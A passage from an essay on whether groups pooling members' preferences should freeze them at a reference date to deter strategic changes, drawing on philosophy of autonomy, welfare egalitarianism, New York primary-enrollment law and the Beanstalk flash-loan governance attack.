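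Unlike the fox, who changes what he wants to fit what he will get, Ann changes what she wants in order to get something else. But her contentment with Z could also arise the way the fox's does. If she expects the group to do nothing, she may persuade herself that doing nothing isn't so bad, and so gain influence without scheming.

Elster doesn't object to people who knowingly shape their wants to fit their limits, which he calls character planning. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) asks what separates the planner from the fox. The difference can't just be awareness, because hunger and most other ordinary wants also arise unplanned. Nor can it be that the planner follows her higher-order desires, meaning desires about what to desire, since those can be suspect too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a woman whose upbringing has made her want to be obedient, and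 who therefore wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes.

Colburn's own answer is covert influence, an explanation for a preference that holds only while the person is unaware of it. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, people come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its own sake. Once they know about the frames, they must either find another reason to want it or disown the craving.

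The Ann who wanted to win meets that standard, because she knows exactly why she dislikes Y. She also seems to meet the conditions that the philosopher John Christman set out in 1991, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. She didn't resist the way her dislike developed, nothing kept her from reflecting on it, and her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. But she might fail on self-deception if she can keep up the dislike only by exaggerating Y's faults to herself.

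Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection on how it arose. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that this condition doesn't specify how much alienation counts, and that it rules out too little if only deep alienation counts. Ann feels no alienation, since her dislike of Y is about to get her X.

The Ann who read the report also passes this test, so it can't distinguish between the two Anns. It can identify preferences that aren't really a person's own, but Ben never claimed that Ann's dislike of Y wasn't hers.

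### What would the January Ann have thought?

The group might do better to consult the Ann it has on record. Would she, on reflection, have endorsed the change?

If the question is asked in that form, the strategic change counts, because the January Ann planned it and would be delighted that it worked. The group has to ask her to ignore the vote and say whether Y deserves a 0.3. She would then say that Y deserves 0.7, and that she already knew everything she would think about in the spring. If the group told her about the well, she would agree that 0.3 was about right, provided she already cared about her neighbour.

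A similar test is to predict what the January Ann would want if she knew more and thought better, as coherent extrapolated volition would, and to count a change only if it matches the prediction. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, gives a standard definition of what the group would be predicting. A person's ideally considered preferences are those she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors. Ann gets closer to these preferences by reading the water report, but not by dwelling on Y's faults.

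These two tests can give different results, because the earlier Ann's opinion reflects her blind spots, and extrapolating her preferences is supposed to remove them. Arneson gives the example of a Buddhist who becomes a Hindu. He says that if the convert is right to think her new values cognitively superior, they should count for more than the ones she discarded. Her Buddhist self might well have called the conversion a mistake. Extrapolation could still support counting the new values, but only if somebody can predict that better reasoning leads from Buddhism to Hinduism, and few groups would want to vote on whether it does.

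Extrapolation also doesn't require Ann to change. If learning about the well would have turned Ann against Y in January, the group should use 0.3 even if she never opens the report. The same applies to Ben. Suppose he cares about the neighbour too, and the news would lower his value for Y from 1 to 0.6. Y then totals 0.9 and loses badly to X, although neither member has changed their mind.

A group that acts on what its members would want after deliberation, rather than what they want now, may give them things they can't enjoy. Arneson therefore separates first-best preferences, which assume that deliberation could change what you want without difficulty, from second-best ones, which allow for how hard your actual tastes are to change. His example is a birthday present for someone whose love of cheap thrills is firmly fixed. A volume of Shelley would suit the person's first-best preferences,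 but a bottle of jug wine will do more good.

This advice is sensible for presents, but it would let Ann get around the test. If she makes her dislike of Y impossible to change, she can say that Y would now be wasted on her, and judged by second-best preferences, she would be right. A group that allows for stubbornness should therefore count only the stubbornness its members had in January.

The tests disagree most about changes of taste that involve neither scheming nor new facts. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish preferences that change because we learn something from those that change fundamentally. They think fundamental changes happen, but note that philosophers might deny this and hold that only our information changes. If only information changes, extrapolation could in principle admit every honest change. If fundamental changes do happen, a group that relies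 on extrapolation will hold people to tastes they have outgrown, as with the man who stopped liking rock and roll before his birthday. The table adds such a case, in which Ann just gets tired of Y.

| | Ann changes in order to win | Ann learns about the well | Ann gets tired of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she have changed with the same information and no influence? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she accept how she changed? | Yes, unless she deceived herself | Yes | Yes |
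| Leaving the vote aside, would the earlier Ann have endorsed the change? | No | Yes, if she cared about the neighbour | Probably not |
| Would extrapolating from the earlier Ann predict it? | No | Yes, if she cared about the neighbour | Only if reflection would have shown that she would tire of it |

Going by this table alone, the best test seems to be whether she would have changed without the influence. It excludes the manoeuvre and admits both honest changes. Its weakness is that someone has to find out whether she would have changed anyway.

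### When Ann can alter her memory

Suppose Ann visits a hypnotist, who removes her liking for Y. On her instructions, he also erases her memory of the visit and gives her a false memory of a miserable week living with Y. When the group asks why she changed, she describes the week. She believes what she says, so she would pass a lie detector test about her reasons as well as her preferences.

The true answer to the group's question hasn't changed, since Ann would never have seen the hypnotist without the prospect of influence. But now nobody in the room knows that answer, including Ann. By Colburn's standard, her influence on herself wasn't covert while she plotted openly, but it became covert once her dislike of Y depended on her not knowing where it came from. The group can apply this standard only if it knows about the hypnotist. If it tells Ann about him, she may find other reasons to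 dislike Y. The hypnotist would then no longer explain her preference, and she would pass after all.

People can be wrong about why their preferences changed even when no one has manipulated them. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman concedes that accounts of autonomy based on self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A group that relies on members' explanations to decide which changes count will therefore favor a schemer who explains his change well over an honest member who explains hers poorly.

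Tests that start from what Ann wanted in January are less exposed to this, because they rely on a record of those wants and the facts about Y rather than on her account of the spring. If she says that Y contaminates the well, the group can have the water analysed. Her miserable week is harder to check, because only Ann can report how it felt to live with Y. Yet experience is one of the best reasons to change one's mind, so a group that accepts only evidence it can check will reject many of the changes it most wanted to count.

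Ann could also change the facts. If she buys the neighbour's house, the January Ann, told that she would soon be drinking from that well, would have disliked Y as well, even if she had never cared about the neighbour. Everything Ann tells the group is true. To exclude this, the group would have to ask whether she would have bought the house anyway, which is a question about her reasons again. (At least it costs her a house.)

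### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, what a society owes to people who cultivate tastes that are expensive to satisfy. Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality*, attacked equality of welfare, the ideal that everyone should be equally satisfied. One of his objections was that it would compensate people for expensive tastes they had acquired on purpose.

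Suppose Louis and Marie share £90 and each gets one unit of welfare from every pound. They are equally well off with £45 each. Louis then teaches himself to love vintage claret, and now needs £2 for every unit. To make them equal again, society has to give him £60 and Marie £30, which leaves both with 30 units. Marie now has less money and less welfare than before. Louis is also worse off by his new tastes, but he is better off by his old ones, since £60 would have given him 60 units.

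Dworkin would equalise resources instead, so Louis keeps his £45 and pays for the claret out of it. For a group, this suggests freezing what each member gets and leaving their preferences alone. This is attractive when the group is dividing money. X and Y can't be divided, but Ann and Ben could have equal control by taking turns to choose. Ann would pick X and Ben would pick Y, and neither could gain an extra turn by wanting something different. The drawback is that the group's total, by the original preferences, would average 1.6 per decision, compared with 1.7 if it chose Y every time.

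Arneson agrees about Louis but thinks that resources are the wrong thing to equalise. His ideal is equal opportunity for welfare. He pictures a decision tree for each person at the start of adulthood, showing every choice they could make throughout life and the likely results. The value of each path through the tree is the total satisfaction the person could expect from it. People have equal opportunity if their best paths have the same value, as do their second-best paths and all the rest, and they are equally able to choose among them, or if society makes up for the differences. Louis had as good a tree as Marie and chose an expensive path, so Arneson thinks nobody owes him compensation.

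Arneson's scheme also has a reference date, set separately for each person, but it fixes people's prospects rather than their preferences. As a guide to what a group should freeze, it is close to the middle position. Someone who voluntarily cultivates a new taste gets no extra help unless that taste is cognitively superior to the one it replaced, but someone whose tastes changed unavoidably may get it. Arneson mentions a person from a closed community, such as the Amish, who loses his faith, moves to the city and has no idea how to satisfy ordinary secular wants. Equal treatment may require giving him more than the locals get.

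Copying this directly raises two problems. First, Arneson counts only self-interested preferences, so his measure would leave out Ann's concern for her neighbour's well. Second, he admits in a note that changing preferences make it hard to say which path is the most prudent, but doesn't explain how to deal with them. If Ann values Y differently on different branches, somebody still has to decide which of her valuations to use.

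The economist Marc Fleurbaey disagrees most sharply with any kind of freeze. In *Freedom with forgiveness* (2005), he defends giving a fresh start to people who come to think they have mismanaged their share, even if the steadily frugal have to pay for it. He considers the ability to change one's mind an important freedom. Calo-Blanco (2016), in *Health, responsibility and taxation with a fresh start*, sets out the case against him, which is that people may fake regret to get the money and that it seems unfair to reward them for frugality they never practised. Fleurbaey replies that hardly anyone would object if fresh starts were free, so the real complaint is about the cost to others, which all redistribution involves.

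Albertsen's *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices* (2015) shows how large that cost can become. He examines a scheme by Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert in which everybody has 300 units to spend over two periods. Half of them spend everything on healthy living. The other half spend 150 units on junk food in the first period, and half of this group then regret it. By their new preferences, they have wasted those units. The scheme taxes everybody 30 units in the first period and offers the junk food eaters a voucher for 120 units of healthy living. Everyone then has 270 units' worth of what they finally want.

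The voucher is a clever test of sincerity, because anyone who still prefers junk food has no use for it. But it can't stop someone who plans a real change. A person who knew she would come to love salad could have 120 units of junk food first and 270 units of healthy living afterwards, leaving less for other people.

Albertsen's own objections apply even if no one is scheming. If people can spend at their own pace, someone who spends 200 units on junk food before regretting it has a stronger claim than someone who spends 150. Some people also change their minds twice, so he adds a third period in which the regretful go back to junk food. If they get a fresh start each time, they have used 420 units by the end, according to the figures in his table, while everyone else has used 260.

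For a group, Fleurbaey's view implies the opposite of a freeze. If Ann really regrets her support for Y, the group should count her new preference and help to undo the damage. His best policy combines this forgiveness with restrictions on what people can do early on, such as compulsory saving, so that they have less to regret. Calo-Blanco gets a similar result for health care, where the best scheme taxes people's non-medical spending as well as paying for extra treatment. A group could apply the same idea by avoiding decisions that it can't reverse. The argument doesn't apply if Ann changed her preference in order to win, since she then has no regret. Fleurbaey therefore gives the group a reason to be generous about honest changes, but no way to identify them.

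### Making every change wait

The group could delay every change instead of judging motives. A member's new preferences would count only after the group had made *k* more decisions using the old ones. People who really have changed their minds will still hold their new preferences when the delay ends, but the benefit may come too late to be worth the effort for anyone who changed in order to win.

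How long the wait has to be depends on how patient they are. Judged by the preferences she started with, Ann gains 0.3 each time the group picks X instead of Y. Suppose that changing costs her 1, once, and that she values each decision at 0.9 times as much as the one before it. If her change counted immediately, her gains would add up to

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.

With a delay of *k* decisions, she misses the first *k* of these gains, and the rest are worth 3 × 0.9ᵏ. She benefits from gaming the rule only if this is more than 1. With a delay of ten decisions, the remaining gains are worth about 1.05, so she still comes out slightly ahead. With a delay of eleven, they are worth about 0.94, and she is better off leaving her preferences alone.

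| Ann's discount factor | Value of her gains with no delay | Shortest delay that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 decisions |
| 0.9 | 3 | 11 decisions |
| 0.95 | 6 | 35 decisions |
| 0.99 | 30 | 339 decisions |

A delay is therefore a poor defence against people who are patient or can change easily. If Ann lost only 0.01 by changing, the group would need a delay of 55 decisions to deter her, even at a discount factor of 0.9. These figures may overstate the problem, because they ignore how Ann feels while she waits. During the delay, the group keeps choosing Y, which she has taught herself to value at 0.3. If she minds the lost 0.4 each time, a delay of four decisions is enough to deter her.

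Ann could also get around a delay by announcing her dislike of Y at once but acquiring it only when the wait was nearly over. That would postpone the downside along with the gains, and no delay would deter her, because she would discount both by the same factor. So the group has to check at the start that she has really changed, for example by offering her gambles with real stakes, and check again before the new preference takes effect, but it doesn't have to ask why she changed.

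The delay also holds back honest changes. When Ann brings the water report to the group, it goes on choosing Y for eleven more decisions. A board that meets monthly would contaminate the well for nearly a year, and a family choosing its summer holiday would wait eleven years. By Ann's new preferences, the group loses 0.2 with each of those choices, or about 1.37 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If a strategic change is counted, the group loses 0.2 by her old preferences at every decision from then on, or 2 in total. On these figures, and if the delay deters all strategic changes, it is worth having only when more than about 41 per cent of changes would otherwise be strategic. For a permanent freeze, the threshold is 50 per cent. Neither figure includes the harm to the neighbour, who isn't a member and has no weight.

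The group can shorten the wait by combining it with an imperfect test. Suppose it questions everyone who changes, and half of the schemers fool it. Ann must then bear the full burden of changing for a one-in-two chance of the gains. That chance is worth 1.5 × 0.9ᵏ to her on average, so a delay of four decisions is enough to deter her, instead of eleven. Questioning will also turn away some honest people who explain themselves badly. The group could spare at least some of them by immediately counting any change that rests on a fact it can verify, such as the state of a well.

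## Does a fixed date stop gaming or move it earlier?

A reference date blocks only the changes that come after it, so it stops gaming only if nobody expected it. If Ann talked herself out of liking Y the week before the date, the group will keep using her value of 0.3 until the freeze ends.

### What an early change is worth

Suppose Ann's group hasn't announced anything, but she suspects it will soon pool its members' preferences. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to the group using a reference date after her change. Otherwise, assume her change gains her nothing. With the figures used for the waiting period, getting X every time is worth 3 to her and changing makes her worse off by 1. Changing early therefore gains her 3*p* on average before subtracting that loss, so she will do it if *p* is more than one third.

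A gap between the reference date and the first decision also helps, because she has to wait for her reward. If the gap lasts as long as *n* decisions, changing early is worth 3*p* × 0.9ⁿ.

| Ann's probability of a date after her change | Value of changing, with no gap | Shortest gap that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 decisions |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 8 decisions |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 decisions |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | None needed |

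A group that can surprise its members therefore needs little or no gap, and a group that can't needs a long one.

These figures are based on the overly optimistic assumption that Ann loses as much by changing under a freeze as under any other rule. Under a present-preference rule, she has to keep disliking Y for as long as she wants to win, but under a freeze she only has to dislike it on the reference date. She can start liking Y again the next day, and the group will still have 0.3 on record. If she loses only 0.3 by changing temporarily, she will do it whenever *p* is above one tenth.

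A freeze that everybody expects can therefore do more harm than no freeze. If Ann and Ben's loathing has led the Nash solution to select Z, a rule based on present preferences would return them to Y if they both calmed down, but a freeze would keep them at Z even after the loathing had gone.

### Evidence of what people used to want

A group can choose an earlier date, before anyone suspected that their preferences from that time would count. But then it has to find out what its members wanted at a time when nobody was asking them.

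Suppose the minutes from that January show that Ann voted for X over Y and for Y over Z. Those votes fit any value for Y between 0 and 1. The group should choose X if that value is below 0.5 and Y if it is above, so the minutes don't determine which to choose. If the group uses the midpoint, 0.5, X and Y tie.

Somebody has to fill such gaps from memory, and the members have an interest in the answer. Ann can say she never thought much of Y, and she may even believe it, since people who have stopped liking something can easily forget how much they once liked it. She could also forge a letter and date it January, though other people's copies would help to expose that.

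A record that Ann shaped in advance is harder to deal with. Suppose she already suspects in January that somebody will consult the minutes one day, so she speaks against Y at every meeting while liking it as much as ever. The minutes are genuine and correctly dated, but they mislead readers about what she wanted. She didn't have to change her preferences, and by the time the group consults the minutes, it is too late to test her with gambles.

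The best evidence would be what Ann paid for or gave up when she had no reason to misrepresent her preferences. Better still, the group could test everyone's preferences with real stakes every January and file the results. But this would warn members that somebody may use the file, so the better the records are, the less likely a cutoff date is to surprise anyone.

Institutions that fix votes at an earlier date mostly avoid this problem by freezing something officials or computers already record, rather than what people want.

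### New York's locked box

American parties usually choose their candidates in primary elections. In New York, only a party's enrolled members may vote in its primary. Supporters of one party can therefore enroll in another to influence whom it nominates, a practice called raiding.

For decades, a registered voter in New York who wanted to join or switch parties had to put a form in a locked box at least 30 days before the November general election. Officials opened the box only after the election, and the voter could then take part in the next year's primary. The deadline fell about eight months before a presidential primary and eleven months before any other. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this rule 5–4 in *Rosario v. Rockefeller* (1973).

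The majority relied on the appeals court's reasoning that "few persons have the effrontery or the foresight" to raid under such a rule. A Democrat planning a raid needs foresight because the deadline is so early, and effrontery because he has to enroll as a Republican a few weeks before voting Democratic. Since ballots are secret, nobody else would know of the inconsistency, so it may not have troubled a lone raider much. The argument is stronger against organised raiding, because a politician could hardly ask supporters to vote for his party in November and, in the same weeks, to enroll in the other one.

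New York law already let any party member challenge another's enrollment, and a judge could cancel it after a hearing if the voter wasn't in sympathy with the party's principles. The majority thought this useless against large-scale raiding, because it required an inquiry into each voter's mind and removed one name at a time. A group that tried to sort its members' preference changes by motive would have the same trouble.

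### Voters who had honestly changed their minds

Nobody accused the voters who sued in *Rosario* of raiding. They were old enough to enroll before the deadline of 2 October 1971 but didn't hand in their forms until that December, so they couldn't vote in the June 1972 primary. They argued that the rule made people choose a party before they could know the candidates or the issues. The majority answered that they could have enrolled in time and had chosen not to. It added that a voter who planned ahead could vote in a different party's primary every year.

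Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court, called the rule an "absolute freeze" that shut out people who had good reasons for changing party late. He wrote that most people join a party because its current candidates and issues appeal to them, and that these often aren't apparent eight to eleven months ahead. He doubted that many voters would bother to manipulate the system, and he saw little danger in voters who had never belonged to a party.

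His argument depends on how many late changes are honest, as did the choice behind the veil between a freeze and a responsive rule. The majority gave no count of raiders. A low count in New York wouldn't have settled much anyway, since it could mean that few people wanted to raid or that the rule was deterring them. Evidence from places where raiding is easy would be more useful. There is a little in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Yale v. Curvin* (1972), which quotes a ruling's observation that 44 states had no comparable restriction and their party systems had survived. This suggests raiding wasn't destroying parties, though it doesn't show how often people raided.

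In *Kusper v. Pontikes* (1973), eight months after *Rosario*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule with the same purpose. The rule barred anyone who had voted in one party's primary from voting in another party's for 23 months. Harriet Pontikes had voted in the Republican primary for Chicago's city offices in February 1971 and wanted to vote in the Democratic primary of March 1972. The majority held that the rule "locked" voters into a party.

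The length of the wait mattered, but the justices put more weight on what a voter could do about it. A New Yorker could switch parties every year by filing on time. To vote in the 1972 primary, Pontikes would have had to give up her vote in February 1971, and after that she could do nothing to qualify.

If a group applied that test to preferences, it would find that a reference date deters gaming best when it is a surprise, which is also when nobody can comply with it. Ann can't go back to January and register that she no longer likes Y. Announcing the date in advance would let her act in time, but it would also let others game the rule. Even then, an honest member can't file a preference she doesn't have yet, which was Powell's complaint about *Rosario*. The two cases concern constitutional rights, so they don't bind a family or a committee, but members who lose influence under a surprise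 date will probably feel much as Pontikes did.

### After New York moved the date

New York's old deadline sometimes excluded people whom nobody would suspect of raiding. In 2016 it fell 193 days before the presidential primary, while other states with closed primaries typically set theirs about two months before, according to The Week's *It's hardest to change your political party in New York*. Struyk (2016), in *Donald Trump's Kids Eric and Ivanka Miss Deadline to Vote*, reported that two of Trump's children had missed the deadline and couldn't vote for him in the primary.

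The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6532A* (2019) abolished the sealed box. Under New York State's *N.Y. Election Law Section 5-304*, a registered voter's change of party now takes effect at once if it arrives by 14 February, and otherwise a week after the June primary. The 2026 primary is on 23 June, according to Tompkins County's *Last day to change party enrollment is February 14* (2026), which is 129 days after the deadline. The general election no longer falls between the deadline and the primary, so a raider doesn't need the effrontery that the appeals court had counted on voters lacking.

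Before the 2021 primary for mayor of New York City, thousands of voters changed their party registration ahead of a known deadline. Almost 70 per cent of the city's voters were Democrats, so the winner of the Democratic primary was likely to become mayor. The news site THE CITY described organisers who urged some of the 1.6 million voters outside the party to enroll in time to help a moderate win. Bloomberg (2021) reported that more than 22,500 people switched to the Democrats between 1 January and the deadline, during a campaign to which the venture capitalist Lisa Blau had given at least $1.5 million. About 9,100 of them had been Republicans, and most of the rest had belonged to no party.

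Whether this was gaming depends on the definition. Blau called it civic engagement, and people who want a moderate mayor aren't sabotaging anyone by voting for one. But if they still sympathised with another party, they were raiding as *Rosario* defines it, which is joining a different party to influence its primary. Either way, the campaign had moved to January and February. The figures don't show how many people would have switched without the campaign, or how many more would have switched if they could have waited until May. They show that a known date leaves room for organised switching beforehand, but they don't show that it deters nobody.

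In 2024 another group tried the same thing when George Latimer challenged Congressman Jamaal Bowman in a Democratic primary north of the city. Fox News (2024) reported that the group's $1.6 million campaign to enroll voters as Democrats before the deadline included 77,629 mailers and 6,473 phone calls. Murphy, in *1300 Republicans Switch Parties to Vote in Democratic Primary for Congress*, reported more than 1,300 switches in the district, citing unnamed sources. With 88 per cent of the vote counted, Latimer led by 44,371 to 31,555, according to The White Plains Examiner. Even if all the switchers had voted for him, they would have supplied about a tenth of that lead.

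The appeals court had thought that no politician could openly ask people to join one party and vote for another. In the Bukharian Times' *Why Bukharian Jews Must Register as Democrats by Feb. 14*, a community advocate does nearly that. He urges readers to enroll as Democrats for practical reasons and tells them they can still vote Republican in November. Under the old rule, he would have had to make this appeal in the autumn, during the general election campaign. He might have found that more embarrassing, but he sounds as if he would have done it anyway.

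New York also freezes only voters who are already registered. *Changing Party Affiliation for a Primary Election* (Reagan, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a lawsuit in which two voters challenged a rule that let newcomers enroll until 25 days before a primary but made registered voters wait until after the next general election. A milder difference remains. In 2026 new voters could register until 13 June, ten days before the primary, according to CBS News' *How and when to vote early in New York's 2026 primary election* (2026). Powell would have approved, since he thought the danger came from people who already had a party. But if a group freezes its members' preferences and leaves its membership open, Ann has a reason to bring in her cousin, whose preferences aren't frozen.

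Party enrollment is easier to change than a preference. A Republican can enroll as a Democrat for four months without feeling any different, while Ann would have to spend those months disliking something she used to like. New York's experience may therefore lead us to overestimate how readily people would change what they want ahead of a fixed date. But a single voter has almost no chance of deciding a primary, and Ann can decide her group's choice alone. If thousands of people will fill in a form for so little influence, someone in her position might go to much more trouble.

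### A billion dollars' worth of votes

A much shorter gap can work when the manipulation is expensive to keep up. Users of Beanstalk Farms, a cryptocurrency project, voted on changes to its software, and those who held more of its currency had more votes. *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft* (Schneier, 2022) describes how somebody borrowed enough of the currency to control the vote, then approved a transfer of $182 million.

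The money came from a flash loan, which requires no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the computer network cancels the whole transaction and the lender keeps the money. This lets someone with hardly any money control a very large sum for an instant.

Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes the attack on Beanstalk, whose rules let an emergency proposal take effect at once if it was at least 24 hours old and had two thirds of the votes. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough currency to file two proposals. One was a $250,000 donation to Ukrainian relief, which drew attention, and the other would empty the project's funds. A day later, the attacker borrowed more than a billion dollars, converted it into votes and passed the second proposal. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the profit at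 about $76 million, well below the project's total loss.

Beanstalk had a waiting period, but it applied to proposals, not votes. Users had a day to study what the attacker had filed, but no time to respond to voting power acquired moments before it was used. The project's auditor blamed a voting flaw that flash loans could exploit, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, though the developers disputed the auditor's account.

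A reference date for the votes would have stopped this particular attack. A blockchain is a shared record that grows in numbered batches of transactions, called blocks, so anybody can work out what each account held at the end of an earlier block. If a project counts votes by holdings at the end of the block before someone files a proposal, a flash loan adds no votes. The borrower must repay a loan taken during that block before it ends, and a loan taken later doesn't change the earlier balance.

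An attacker could still buy or borrow votes before the snapshot. Whoever files the proposal also decides when the snapshot happens, so an attacker who files it knows the date in advance. Borrowing a billion dollars for a day at 5 per cent a year would cost about $137,000, which is little beside a profit of $76 million. The main obstacle would be getting the loan, because no sensible lender would give a stranger a billion dollars overnight without security. A snapshot therefore protects a project much less against people who can afford a controlling stake than against those who can't.

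Counting earlier holdings also creates a new way to game the vote, because a voter can sell everything after the snapshot and still vote. He could then approve a proposal that ruins the project without losing any money, while the people who bought his currency bear the loss and have no say.

The Beanstalk attacker acquired weight, much as Dr. Evil did with his copies, and nobody changed what they wanted. The case is still the most favourable one for a reference date, because the blockchain keeps an exact history that no voter can forge or misremember. A group that freezes preferences has no such record. Beanstalk also helps to show how long the gap after the reference date has to be. A single block is enough to stop flash loans, since the borrower can't hold the money for longer. In New York four months weren't enough to prevent a campaign, since anybody can hold a party label indefinitely.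 Real preferences probably lie somewhere in between, and a gap will deter Ann more if she finds it unpleasant to live with her new view of Y in the meantime.

### Changing the date again

Few groups can keep one date forever. New York moved its deadline in 2019, and when state and city officials gave voters conflicting dates in 2021, the governor extended it to 16 February. THE CITY reported that a coalition was already asking for 28 May. Five years later, people are still challenging the rule. *Primary voting for independents proposed* (Post-Journal, 2026) describes a bill that would let voters without a party choose one primary to vote in, and *New York Independent Voters File Federal Lawsuit Against New York’s Closed Primaries* (Winger, 2026) reports a suit filed on 1 October. Wyoming, by contrast, moved its deadline earlier. In 2016 it was about two weeks before the election, but a 2023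 law that the state's highest court has now upheld requires voters to enroll 96 days before the primary.

When a group updates its record of members' preferences, it includes honest changes, but anyone who expected the new date can also benefit. If the update comes every 1 January, *p* is 1 and Ann can change in December. If the group instead promises never to update, her behaviour depends on whether she believes it. Suppose she missed the original date and thinks that, after five more decisions, the group may switch to a record recent enough to include a change she makes now. A switch would make that change worth 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77. She will change if she thinks the chance of a switch is better than about 56 per cent. A group that has already broken its promise once will find it hard to keep her estimate below that.

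The group could draw the date by lot. Before each decision, it would have a fixed chance of testing everyone's preferences again, with real stakes, and would use the new results from then on. To deter Ann, that chance has to be below one in 21. An honest member whose preferences changed would then wait through more than 20 decisions on average before the change counted, rather than the eleven under an ordinary waiting period. The lottery needs a longer average wait because it sometimes updates almost at once, and Ann values early gains more than late ones.

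The only advantage of unannounced tests over a waiting period is that Ann can't wait until the last moment to acquire her dislike of Y, because she never knows when a test will come. She also can't safely start liking Y again on any given day, since another test may follow.

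## How much real change would a freeze ignore?

Surprise dates, waiting periods and random tests all hold back honest members along with schemers. The harm depends on how often people really change what they want, and on whether opinion shifts because members change their minds or because new members replace old ones.

Suppose the group chooses between X and Y some years after the reference date. Let *q* now be the chance that Ann has honestly come to value Y at 0.3 instead of 0.7, and *g* the chance that she would persuade herself to value it at 0.3 if doing so would let her win. As before, the group loses 0.2 if it ignores an honest change or follows a strategic one. On average, a freeze loses 0.2*q* and a present-preference rule loses 0.2*g*, so the freeze is better only when *g* is greater than *q*.

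Ann has as much reason to scheme in the first year as in the twentieth, but honest changes pile up as the record gets older. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that Ann changes her mind, if she hasn't done so already. After *n* years,

*q* = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If *g* is 30 per cent, the freeze becomes the worse rule in year 18, when *q* rises from 29.1 to 30.5 per cent. Both inputs are only illustrations, and the result is sensitive to them, so the table gives the year in which the freeze becomes the worse rule for other values.

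| Chance of honest change each year | *g* = 10% | *g* = 30% | *g* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Year 22 | Year 72 | Year 139 |
| 1% | Year 11 | Year 36 | Year 69 |
| 2% | Year 6 | Year 18 | Year 35 |
| 5% | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 14 |

The calculation also makes the freeze look better than it is. If Ann has honestly come to like Y less, she has no need to scheme, so the present-preference rule loses only 0.2*g*(1 − *q*). That moves the result from year 18 to year 13. Honest changes can also be larger. If Ann comes to think Y is as bad as Z, ignoring her change loses 0.5, whereas a scheme never loses more than 0.2 however much she changes her preferences, because the group measures that loss by her old ones. If all honest changes were that large, the original calculation would give year 7.

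However, the freeze does better in the early years, and a group that must choose one rule and keep it should count those years too. With one decision a year, all equally important, the freeze's total losses first exceed the other rule's in year 37. So on the original figures, a group should drop its freeze around year 18 if it can, but could reasonably accept a 36-year freeze if it can't end it early.

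New York's party switchers don't provide a figure for *g* because they changed their party label, not their preferences. There is much better evidence about *q*.

### Asking the same people three times

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting changes among American adults. They used the General Social Survey, whose interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times over four years, in three overlapping rounds between 2006 and 2014. The 183 items covered politics, race, sex, religion, and habits such as going to church or meeting friends in a bar.

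Two answers from the same person can't distinguish a change of mind from a slip or a passing mood, but a third can help. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, their first answer predicts the third as well as their second does. If they really update their views, the second answer is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation to each item:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

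Here φ is 0.5 if views are settled, and it approaches 1 as more people make lasting changes to their views. (β measures how predictable the answers are, and α is a constant.) φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most items, and 75 of the 183 items showed no evidence of lasting change.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time, and 147 of those kept their new answer the third time. If nobody had really changed, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept their new answer by chance. Kiley and Vaisey therefore find evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample. By the same calculation, the share of people who made a lasting change was below 1 per cent on most items and below 5 per cent on every item.

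That subtraction understates the number of people who really changed, because only people who haven't really changed should keep a new answer half the time. If 37 of the 257 had really changed, and half of the other 220 kept their new answer by chance, that would also make 147. So the better estimate is 37 people, or 1.6 per cent. The same correction would double the other estimates, which would still leave most items below 2 per cent over two years, or about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, with *g* at 30 per cent, a freeze stays the better rule for 35 years.

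Kiley and Vaisey point out that their method can miss some changes, because errors in the answers make views look more settled than they are, and the model's constant term absorbs a shift that moves everybody the same way. Such a shift could matter a great deal to a group that adds up its members' preferences, because it's the most likely to change the result.

Longer studies find more change, but not much more. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that had followed people for up to 36 years. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that 297 of Lersch's 428 questions fitted a model in which each person drifts steadily in some direction, while 112 fitted a model of settled views. But the average drift was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If opinions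 follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population past about 3 per cent of other people. Edelmann and colleagues also analysed 609 items from five countries themselves, and found that change is common but usually small compared with the differences between people.

A freeze can often ignore small changes without harm. If Ann's value for Y drifts from 0.7 to 0.65, for example, Y still wins. Only changes that would alter the group's choice belong in *q*. But in a large, evenly divided group, a small drift by many people in the same direction can alter that choice.

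### What a group should write down

Most of the 257 people who changed their answer about abortion had probably not changed their minds. A group that records everyone's preferences on a single day will therefore also freeze some passing moods. Where views are settled, the best guess at a person's next answer is the average of their earlier ones, so a group would do better to average records from several dates. Averaging would also make the record harder to game in advance, because Ann would have to dislike Y on all or most of those dates.

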